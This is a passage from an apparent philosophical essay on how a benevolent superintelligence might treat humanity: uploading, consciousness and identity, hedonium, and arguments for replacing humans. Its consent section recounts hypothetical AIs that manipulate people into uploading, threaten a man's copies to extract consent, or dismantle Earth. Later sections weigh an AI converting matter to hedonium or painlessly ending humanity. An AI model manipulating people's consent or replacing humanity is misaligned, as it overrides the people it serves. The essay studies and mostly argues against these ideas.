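Safety is the simplest reason to upload someone. Even if a superintelligence cured ageing and every disease, people could still die in accidents. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, they would live for 10,000 years on average. If restoring a backup brings back the same person, an upload with backups in several places could survive the destruction of its computer and lose only its memories since the last backup.

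The other reason is that a given amount of energy might support many more uploads than biological people. The power an upload needs is

P = C / η,

where C is the number of operations per second that reproduce the brain's work and η is the number of operations a computer performs per joule. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, takes 10¹⁶ operations per second as a central value for the brain, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. He estimates that 2026 hardware manages about 10¹² operations per joule in practice. An upload would then need about 10 kilowatts, or anywhere from 1 to 100.

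The brain uses about 20 of the body's 100 watts, but people also use energy to heat homes, drive cars and make things. World energy use is about 2.5 kilowatts per person. On present hardware an upload would need about 10 kilowatts, four times as much, so the case for uploading relies on better hardware. With computers 1,000 times as efficient, an upload would need 10 watts, and one person's present share of energy would support 250 uploads. By Sharma's figures, the brain is 50 to 5,000 times as efficient as 2026 hardware, so such an improvement doesn't look impossible.

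The larger uncertainty is how much of the brain's detail an upload has to reproduce. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the simplest models of a firing neuron take 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, while models of its ion channels (the pores that carry its electrical signals) can take more than a thousand. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, uses 1,200 for an ion-channel model, and assumes 100 billion neurons with about 8,000 synapses each. Multiplying these figures gives:

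| What the upload reproduces | Operations per second | Power on 2026 hardware | Power on hardware 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple model of each neuron | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.4 to 4 kilowatts | 0.4 to 4 watts |
| Ion channels, with each neuron as one unit | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 120 kilowatts | 120 watts |
| Ion channels at every synapse | about 10²¹ | 1 gigawatt | 1 megawatt |

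On 2026 hardware, the last kind of upload would need a large power station to itself. Physical limits may keep its power use high even on better hardware. Landauer's principle permits at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, this upload would still need about 3 kilowatts, more than a person's present share. A computer would have to run very cold or avoid most erasures to use less power.

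At the other extreme, Sandberg cites a model in which a neuron loses only about one bit each time it fires. The whole brain would then lose about 10¹¹ bits per second, which would require less than a billionth of a watt at Landauer's limit. He calls this a very weak bound, and nobody knows how to build a mind that runs on close to that little power.

Even if uploads turn out to use little energy, saving energy is a poor reason to upload Anna against her will. The sunlight that reaches Earth comes to about 21 megawatts per person, enough for two million uploads at 10 watts each. But nearly all of the Sun's light misses Earth, and a superintelligence that wanted to create more happy minds could use that light to run them.

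### Whether an upload would be conscious

Uploading does not preserve a person if the upload has no experiences. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a paper he published in 2010, describes two camps. Functionalists think a system is conscious if its parts affect one another in the right way, whatever it is made of. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious.

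Chalmers leans towards functionalism and defends it by imagining that surgeons replace a brain bit by bit. Each new part responds to its neighbours exactly as the old one did, so the patient behaves as before and keeps saying that nothing has changed. If the finished upload is not conscious, consciousness must have disappeared during the replacement.

Chalmers concludes that consciousness would remain throughout the gradual replacement of a patient's neurons, because he finds both ways of losing it implausible. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, had switched consciousness off. If it faded gradually instead, the patient would at some stage lose, say, all experience of colour or all experience of sound without noticing.

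Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, few will doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. That prediction may be right, but the friends' reports would not be evidence either way, because the replacement parts are designed to produce the same words whether or not anyone is experiencing anything. The argument has to rest on how strange it would be for a person to lose most of their experience without noticing. Something similar does happen to some people who go blind after damage to the visual cortex and insist that they can see. But their judgement is impaired, while Chalmers's patient would reason as well as ever.

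The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a version of the biological view in 2025. He argues that what a brain does can't be separated from what it is as cleanly as a program can be separated from its hardware. Neurons constantly use energy to keep themselves alive, and the brain regulates a living body. If consciousness depends on those processes, a program that only simulates them might not be conscious.

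Chalmers accepts that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but says a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect. He also assumes that a perfect working copy of each part is possible. Seth questions whether such a copy would be enough. On his view, the copy may also be harder to build, because a replacement might have to imitate a neuron's chemistry as well as its signals. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the matter, and Chalmers points out that nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness either.

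### Whether it would be the same person

If a person named Anna were uploaded, the upload could be conscious and still not be her. Even a twin who matched her molecule for molecule would be somebody else, and Anna would die if someone killed her and spared the twin. So a perfect copy of her brain's organization doesn't guarantee her survival.

Chalmers gives a pessimistic argument about whether a person survives uploading. Suppose a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and starts an upload, DigiDave. The man in the original body still has Dave's friends and possessions, and it is natural to say that he, not DigiDave, is Dave. If DigiDave isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn DigiDave into Dave.

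The optimistic argument starts from gradual replacement. If surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month, he seems to survive each month's replacement. After 100 months he is entirely an upload, and he didn't die in any of those months. The process could also take hours or minutes. An instant upload is the limiting case, so he should survive that too.

These conclusions conflict, so at least one of the arguments fails. An optimist can say that the scan splits Dave, like a brain whose two halves go on living in separate bodies, and that both resulting people continue his life in the way that matters. A pessimist can say that gradual replacement preserves Dave's identity only because each stage passes it to the next, and an instant upload has no such stages. Chalmers favours optimism but would hesitate before undergoing a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident that people would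 survive a gradual one.

Philosophers in general are no more certain. In a 2009 survey, 38 percent leaned towards thinking that a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter, while 31 percent thought the person would die.

The present route to uploading destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that mapping a brain down to its synapses means preserving it chemically after death, removing it and cutting it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick. A superintelligence that wanted to upload living people gradually would have to invent another method, such as the one Chalmers describes, in which tiny robots each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it.

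### Why an unsure mind would wait

Suppose the superintelligence thinks there is an 80 percent chance that people survive destructive uploading, and it can keep Anna's body healthy, leaving only a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that she dies in an accident. Uploading her now carries a 20 percent risk of killing her. Waiting a century carries a risk of about 1 percent and gives the superintelligence time to study consciousness or develop gradual uploading.

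Waiting also keeps more options open. Anna can still upload next year if she stays in her body, but if destructive uploading kills her, growing a new body for the upload would not bring her back.

The risk is worse when many people upload together. If the biological view is right, uploading kills everyone who does it. If that view has a one-in-five chance of being right, uploading all of humanity carries a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, which is worse than losing a fifth of the population. Nobody would discover the mistake, since the uploads would all report that they felt fine. A careful superintelligence would therefore refuse to upload everyone at once, even if each person was willing to take the risk.

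The balance changes for someone the superintelligence can't cure. If Anna will otherwise die tonight, an 80 percent chance of surviving an upload is much better than none. The balance also changes as the superintelligence becomes more certain that people survive uploading. At 99.9 percent confidence, uploading is as safe as waiting ten years.

### Consent that a superintelligence has arranged

*Friendship is Optimal*, a story published online in 2012, shows how a rule against uploading people without their consent can fail to protect them. An AI called Celestia runs a game about cartoon ponies and aims to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. She can upload only those who consent, so she persuades them. As more people leave, life on Earth gets worse for those who stay, which makes them easier to persuade. Eventually no one is left to object, and she takes the planet apart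 for computing material.

In a hypothetical village of 100 people, everyone could end up uploaded without being lied to. One villager would upload as soon as somebody offered. Another would do so if one neighbour had, another if two had, and so on up to the last, who would upload only if the other 99 had. A single offer would then be enough for all 100 to upload. Everyone would have consented, but 99 of them would have preferred to stay in the village as it was.

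A benevolent superintelligence would have to ask whether Anna would still agree to be uploaded if it had not changed her alternatives. It could not fairly forbid her neighbours to leave, but it could keep the hospital open, deliver food and let uploads visit. It would also have to be honest about what it showed her. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the brain's inner workings, from a simulation, which only matches its outputs. A language model trained on a man's diary might sound exactly like him but would probably invent any childhood memory he hadn't written down. If Anna received a cheerful call from her uploaded husband, she could not tell whether he was an emulation or a simulation.

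A forum dialogue written in answer to the story imagines an AI that seems safer than Celestia. It never lies, obeys explicit orders and can't touch anybody without permission. A man called B agrees to be uploaded but won't let the AI destroy his brain, so it scans him harmlessly and starts running a copy of him. A week later it asks for his body, because the body's atoms would give the copy aeons of happiness, and the copy is begging him to agree.

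B refuses and orders the AI to stop trying to persuade him. The AI then predicts that another AI came into existence inside the simulation just before he gave the order, and that this second AI will spare his copies from torture only if he agrees. The first AI has followed every rule and still expects him to agree.

The AI treats B's consent as an obstacle. It maximizes happiness, and the copy can produce more happiness from the same material, so the copy's interests outweigh his. B also helped create the problem by regarding the copy as himself when he signed up and as a stranger when it wanted his body. The dialogue's author thinks most people's preferences are inconsistent in this way, which would make it hard for any machine to serve them. Some readers accepted the AI's reasoning, and one said they would choose the world of *Friendship is Optimal* over the present one. People who think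 the copy really is B can consistently agree. But a superintelligence that wasn't sure whether a copy was the same person should not let the copy's wishes decide whether the original dies.

### Keeping Earth and keeping records

One compromise is to keep Earth as a reserve for people who want to stay in their bodies. A superintelligence would give up very little by sparing the planet. The reserve would not have to be primitive, since the superintelligence could still offer medicine to anyone who wanted it.

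A reserve would change over time, though. If nobody aged and the population grew by 1 percent a year, it would increase about a thousandfold in 700 years, to eight trillion. Each person's share of Earth's sunlight would fall from 21 megawatts to 21 kilowatts. Growing one person's food would take roughly 10 of those kilowatts if crops turned 1 percent of sunlight into food, leaving little for anything else. The residents would have to limit births or let some people leave. Children born there would need the right to leave anyway, because they never chose to live there.

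Uploads might also vote to use Earth for something other than a reserve, and if each upload had a vote, one person could gain a million votes by making a million copies. The reserve would need protection that a majority couldn't remove. Yudkowsky was reluctant to impose such a permanent rule at the start, though he guessed that humanity would later adopt its own bill of rights.

Another compromise is to scan people and store the records without running them. This suits people who are dying before anyone has settled the arguments about identity, provided the scan doesn't hasten their deaths. Storing a scan postpones the decision to run it, which would create a new person with interests of their own. Storage would also help people who can't decide for themselves, such as those with dementia. A baby can wait until it grows up, but someone with dementia loses more of their memory every year,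 and a scan would preserve what was left.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a map of one human brain would take up between a petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on compression. Storing maps for everyone alive would take between 500 and 50 million times the world's digital storage in 2025. That is far more than we can store, but a superintelligence that could build a Dyson swarm could probably store it.

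For people who died without a scan, Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence might reconstruct them from videos, writings, medical images and other people's memories. These records contain far less information than a brain, so the result might convince everyone who knew the person and still have little of the original mind.

A superintelligence might already be recording people as they die, and if it hides perfectly, the lack of any sign of it is not evidence against it. The records would make death less final, but they would not justify the pain that comes before it. They would also include people who might have refused, and a superintelligence that took consent seriously would have to ask them first.

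## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would transform or replace humanity

A benevolent superintelligence's treatment of humanity would depend on its moral theory. A superintelligence that asks people before it scans them gives great weight to those who already exist. One that cares about welfare wherever it occurs could conclude that the matter in human bodies would be better used to make happier minds, or that people should lose the capacity for pain whether or not they agree.

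### From happiness to hedonium

According to total hedonism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering, no matter who feels them. In *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that a powerful AI that knew this theory to be true might turn everything within reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A human brain is very unlikely to be the best arrangement. Much of it processes detailed images, for example, yet blind people are no less conscious than anyone else. Uploading wouldn't save us, because a simulated human brain would waste resources in the same way. Bostrom therefore thinks we would probably all die.

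The theory doesn't settle whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one, a question Bostrom raises. If they do, the AI might find the single best moment and repeat it across every galaxy. If they don't, a second copy adds nothing, and the AI would need an enormous variety of happy minds, which would look more like a civilization.

An AI could do this without anyone programming hedonism into it. Bostrom considers telling an AI to do what is morally right and letting it work out what that is. This has one advantage over Yudkowsky's proposal that the AI carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes, which might turn out to be cruel. But if the AI discovers that hedonism is true, it will use us up to produce more pleasure.

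A milder instruction is to choose, from the morally permissible acts, the one that humanity's extrapolated wishes favour. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, such as a rule against killing, this permits many acts that would let people survive. But if only the best act is permissible, as total hedonism implies, the milder instruction makes no difference, and we may die under either instruction.

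### A reserve the size of a galaxy

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI uses everything except the Milky Way to produce pleasure. A hundred billion other galaxies would remain for this purpose, so sparing one would reduce the total by only about one part in a hundred billion. Humans and animals would have a galaxy to live in for billions of years. He is inclined to prefer this compromise, and thinks someone can prefer it and still give morality great weight.

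Häggström (2014) disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. He thinks what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant because the choice affects only the Milky Way. Suppose 10²⁴ beings could thrive in the reserve, but hedonium in the same space could support 10⁴⁵ beings who were even happier. If hedonism is true, choosing the reserve is a far greater wrong than all the crimes in history. He compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits, though, that he shares Bostrom's preference.

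In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter (Grace 2015, *Superintelligence 24*), Diego Caleiro replied that the universe may be infinite. If it is, and value adds up across it, setting aside one galaxy would not reduce the total. Another reader pointed out that, by this reasoning, no finite act would matter, including murder.

Häggström's objection is strongest against a mind that is certain of hedonism. Suppose instead that the mind gives hedonism a 99 percent chance of being true and gives a 1 percent chance to a theory on which human survival matters most. If it scores each outcome as a share of the best that each theory allows, setting aside a reserve for humans has an expected loss of about one part in a hundred billion and an expected gain of one part in a hundred, so the reserve is well worth making. But if the mind counts happy beings, the expected loss is about 10²³ times the expected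 gain, using Häggström's numbers. Nobody has settled how to compare theories in such cases. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe both results and find it more plausible that the mind should set something aside for existing humans.

A reserve also would not satisfy a mind that mainly wants to prevent suffering. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that some moral views can't coexist even in separate galaxies. If people in the reserve valued noble struggle, they would suffer for it, and the mind would object wherever they lived.

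### The benevolent world-exploder

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and Popper's principle would make using it the ruler's duty. Smart considered this wicked and rejected the principle.

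Popper had also proposed principles of tolerance and of resistance to tyranny, which might forbid the ruler to act. Smart thought that those principles matter because tyranny causes misery in the long run, which it could not do if everybody were dead.

Many philosophers have used this example to reject negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimize suffering. Knutsson (2019) argues that the more common kind of utilitarianism has the same problem, because it implies that we should kill everyone if slightly happier beings would take our place, even if we already live in a paradise. It even recommends killing in some cases where negative utilitarianism forbids it, such as when the newcomers would have much more happiness than we do but also somewhat more suffering. Knutsson reasonably adds that killing to prevent harm usually seems easier to justify than killing to create extra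 happiness.

A superintelligence that wanted only to end suffering would have a reason to visit other inhabited planets, and to keep watch in case life evolved again. It could do this without capturing much starlight, so astronomers might see no sign of it. But animals have been suffering on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and no superintelligence has stopped it.

The absence of any visible intervention is weaker evidence against a well-meaning superintelligence that would destroy the world than against one that would cure diseases, because nobody would survive the destruction to report it. The observer selection effect therefore weakens the case against some well-meaning superintelligences as well as hostile ones.

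### The argument for stepping aside

Some philosophers think humanity should voluntarily make way for better minds. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that we will be able to build minds with every morally relevant human trait, including love, creativity and a capacity for joy. It also assumes that we could leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can fulfil.

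Shiller then argues from a principle many people accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by ruining the climate, even if the people who suffer for it would never have existed had we chosen differently. If we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain, he sees no good reason to deny that we should make it much better for a small sacrifice. Artificial minds could live better lives than humans with the same land, energy and materials, so he concludes that the decent thing is to let our species end and give them the resources.

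Shiller rules out force and suicide, and allows that people may have a right to keep having children. Artificial descendants could replace humanity gradually as births declined, and they would keep the last humans company. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. A superintelligence with billions of years ahead of it could wait that long.

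The argument supports creating such minds more strongly than it supports ending humanity. Shiller compares two uses of one planet, but a superintelligence could house the new minds elsewhere in the solar system, where nearly all the Sun's light goes unused. Ending humanity would then add only a tiny share to their resources. That share could still support a great many lives, so a strict maximizer would want it, but Shiller's principle applies only to large improvements that require little sacrifice.

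Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways to make a "super-beneficiary", an artificial mind that could gain much more than a human from the same resources. If the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would produce 120 times as much life. The minds might also feel more intense pleasure, because a designer could correct an imbalance that evolution left between pain and pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal brings a comparable gain, so natural selection favored terrible pain more than equally strong pleasure.

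A digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Running it twice as fast takes nearly twice the hardware, so speeding it up adds little to the amount of life each computer can support. But running faster lets an existing mind benefit from enormous wealth in a way that humans mostly can't.

These minds could have a strong claim on our resources even if utilitarianism is false. If a million of them existed and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber humans after 13 months. If each had a vote and an equal right to a basic income, they would control the government, and each human's share of the budget would fall below what a human needs to live. We could prevent this by limiting their votes or their reproduction, but many people would call either policy unjust if we applied it to humans.

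Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. To a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds would create so much wealth. If the resources were the Sun's output, the human share would give each of eight billion people about a quarter of the energy the whole world uses today.

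The agreement would be hard to maintain once humans are the weaker side. One solution is to design most of the new minds to want to uphold it, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether shaping anyone's preferences so precisely would be acceptable. We would probably object if someone did this to human children by editing their genes.

### Worthy successors

The best-known current advocate of replacement is Dan Faggella, the founder of an AI research company. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that by a "worthy successor" he means a being with more ability, intelligence and staying power than the whole human race, and "(subsequently)" more moral value. The word "subsequently" suggests that the moral value follows from the other qualities. But a machine could be cleverer and harder to destroy than all of us together and still feel nothing, in which case it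 is hard to see where its moral value would come from.

The astronomer Martin Rees adds the missing condition, consciousness, in the title of his interview with Faggella on The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. He regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian evolution and a new kind of life. But consciousness alone is not enough either, because we wouldn't step aside for conscious machines that were miserable or cruel.

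Faggella's idea has both supporters and critics. Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* describes a meeting about building an AI so advanced that people would willingly hand over control, and contrasts this with the humanist view that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. In a January 2026 conversation published by NonZero Newsletter (2026), Faggella and the writer Robert Wright discussed whether it matters if AI is sentient and which kinds of succession to avoid.

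People can want artificial descendants without wanting humanity to end. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. That benefit doesn't require anyone to stop having children.

### Replies to the case for replacement

The simplest reply is that it is acceptable for humans to favour their own kind. Governments already do more for their citizens than for poorer foreigners who would benefit more. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression. If a shared social life justifies partiality, it would also justify partiality towards an AI that worked beside us every day, perhaps more than towards strangers on the other side of the world. More importantly, human partiality gives a superintelligence built by aliens no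 reason for restraint, so at most it could protect us from one that we had built to share our partiality.

Rights provide a better defence because they don't depend on who built the mind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines a fleet of conscious, highly advanced aliens on its way to kill us and take Earth's resources. He thinks even Larry Page, the Google founder who reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, would want humanity to win. Alexander argues that aliens willing to kill us are less superior than they think.

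However, rights protect individuals, so they don't rule out the gradual, voluntary decline that Shiller proposes. They also might not have protected us from a superintelligence that reached Earth a billion years ago, when there were no animals, only microbes and other simple life. It could have filled the planet with happy machines without violating anyone's rights, unless beings who had not yet evolved already had a right to exist.

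Another reply is that the new minds might feel nothing. The forum post *Morally valuable post-human futures?* points out that we can't measure happiness by whether a machine achieves its goals, because a paperclip-making machine would then be happy whenever it made a paperclip. The poster imagines an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain", and doubts that anyone would care which way it was set. The poster therefore prefers to value other minds to the extent that they resemble human ones.

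A commenter replied that a species without humour could use the same rule to dismiss our jokes as worthless. That seems right, so similarity to humans may be useful evidence that a mind has feelings but a poor measure of how good those feelings are. Uncertainty about whether the new minds feel anything is still a strong reason to keep humans around. If there is a 10 percent chance that they feel nothing, replacing everyone carries a 10 percent chance of ending all happiness on Earth. Letting humans live alongside them avoids that risk while giving up little.

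Alexander tries to describe the successors he could accept. They should be conscious, and he would prefer them to be separate individuals who care about art, science and philosophy for more than their practical uses. He can imagine a galaxy full of robots that have political squabbles, build monuments and remember humans fondly. He contrasts this with an unconscious machine that turns everything into paperclips, including the records of human history.

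By this standard, hedonium would be a poor successor even if it were conscious and blissful, because it might contain no individuals and no curiosity. A total hedonist would answer that individuality and curiosity are valuable only when they make somebody happy. Alexander also doubts that humans could avoid the problem by merging with machines. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing.

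### Kind aliens and human pain

A benevolent superintelligence could also change people without replacing them. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a story Yudkowsky published online in 2009, a human spaceship meets two alien species. One species, the Babyeaters, eats most of its own children, who are conscious and suffer terribly, and regards this as the foundation of morality. The humans are horrified and consider stopping them by force.

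The second species, the Super Happy People, is much more powerful and has abolished its own pain. Its members are similarly horrified that humans let their children feel pain. They propose a compromise in which every species changes. The Babyeaters would eat their young before they became conscious, humans would stop feeling pain, and the Super Happy People would adopt some values from the other two. In one ending the change goes ahead, and in the other the humans blow up a star to cut the route to the rest of humanity, killing billions of their own people.

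The Super Happy People have no wish to hurt anyone, so the story poses a harder moral question than an invasion would. Anyone who would rescue the Babyeaters' children has to explain why the Super Happy People may not rescue human children. Pain is useful, and people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly, but its usefulness isn't a sufficient answer because a superintelligence could give them a warning that didn't hurt.

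A better answer is that adults can refuse such a change for themselves. But it doesn't settle what should happen to a child who is screaming in pain and would welcome relief. A mind that respected adults' refusals could still remove the pain of injured children and let them decide about any other changes when they grew up.

In essays written at about the same time on what would make a future worth living in, Yudkowsky explains why he would not remove everything unpleasant. In *Value is Fragile*, he argues that losing even one human value could ruin the future. Minds that couldn't get bored, for example, might repeat the same wonderful experience forever. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he criticizes the society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where people are safe and free to enjoy themselves, because far superior minds make all the important decisions.

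A superintelligence that agreed with these essays would leave people with difficult things to do, but it would not need to leave them with malaria.

Repeated changes could also replace a person rather than transform them. A person who stopped feeling severe pain would probably still be the same person. If the superintelligence then removed jealousy, grief, boredom and ambition, the resulting mind might be happier but have little in common with the original. Shulman and Bostrom give this risk to identity as one reason it might be easier to build new happy minds than to make existing people equally happy.

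### What each outcome would look like from Earth

The table assumes that the superintelligence has had time to act on Earth and is free to do so.

| What the mind does | Visible from afar? | Would it already have changed us? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves people in their bodies | Not necessarily; keeping them alive takes very little energy | Yes; it would have cured diseases and offered longer lives |
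| Uploads people | Not necessarily, unless it also creates vast numbers of new minds | Yes; it would have uploaded people or offered to |
| Transforms people | Not necessarily; changing bodies and brains takes little energy | Yes; we would no longer feel severe pain, for example |
| Replaces people with happier minds | Probably, if it wants as many of them as possible | Yes; we would have died out or never evolved |

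In the first three cases, we can learn little from observing the sky. Eight billion uploads running on 10 watts each would use 80 gigawatts, about two parts in ten thousand trillion of the Sun's output, so Earth is the place to look for such a mind.

A superintelligence that replaced people would be easier for astronomers to detect than one that transformed them. A hedonist superintelligence would want nearly all the energy it could get. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes, hopes for a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Galaxy surveys are good at detecting energy use on that scale, and astronomers have not confirmed any. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence against hedonist superintelligences than against other benevolent ones, though they would miss one that stored its energy for later or spread so fast that its light would reach us only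 shortly before it did.

A benevolent superintelligence might want to extend our lives, move us into computers, end our suffering or replace us with happier beings. Each aim would give it a reason to change something on Earth, but we see none of these four outcomes. Even if it kept Earth as a reserve, it would still have a reason to help, for example by sending medicine. If it can reach Earth and is free to act, an untouched Earth makes sense only if it also follows a rule against interfering that forbids even secret help.

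The rule could come from the superintelligence's makers. Bostrom notes that an AI designed to act only on its makers' shared wishes might do nothing for outsiders if enough of the makers objected. He worries that animals and digital minds could lose protection in this way. Humans would be in the same position if the makers were aliens. However, a mind that ignored us for this reason would not be fully benevolent towards us, because its concern for our welfare would depend on its makers' approval.

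A superintelligence that followed a rule against interfering with inhabited planets could still build Dyson swarms around stars with no life nearby. To explain why we see no sign of it in the sky, as well as why Earth is untouched, we must also suppose that it wants very little energy or avoids using energy where we could see it. A superintelligence that aimed to maximize total happiness would accept that restriction only if using the energy would somehow reduce happiness in the long run, since the energy of every unused star could be used to make somebody happy.
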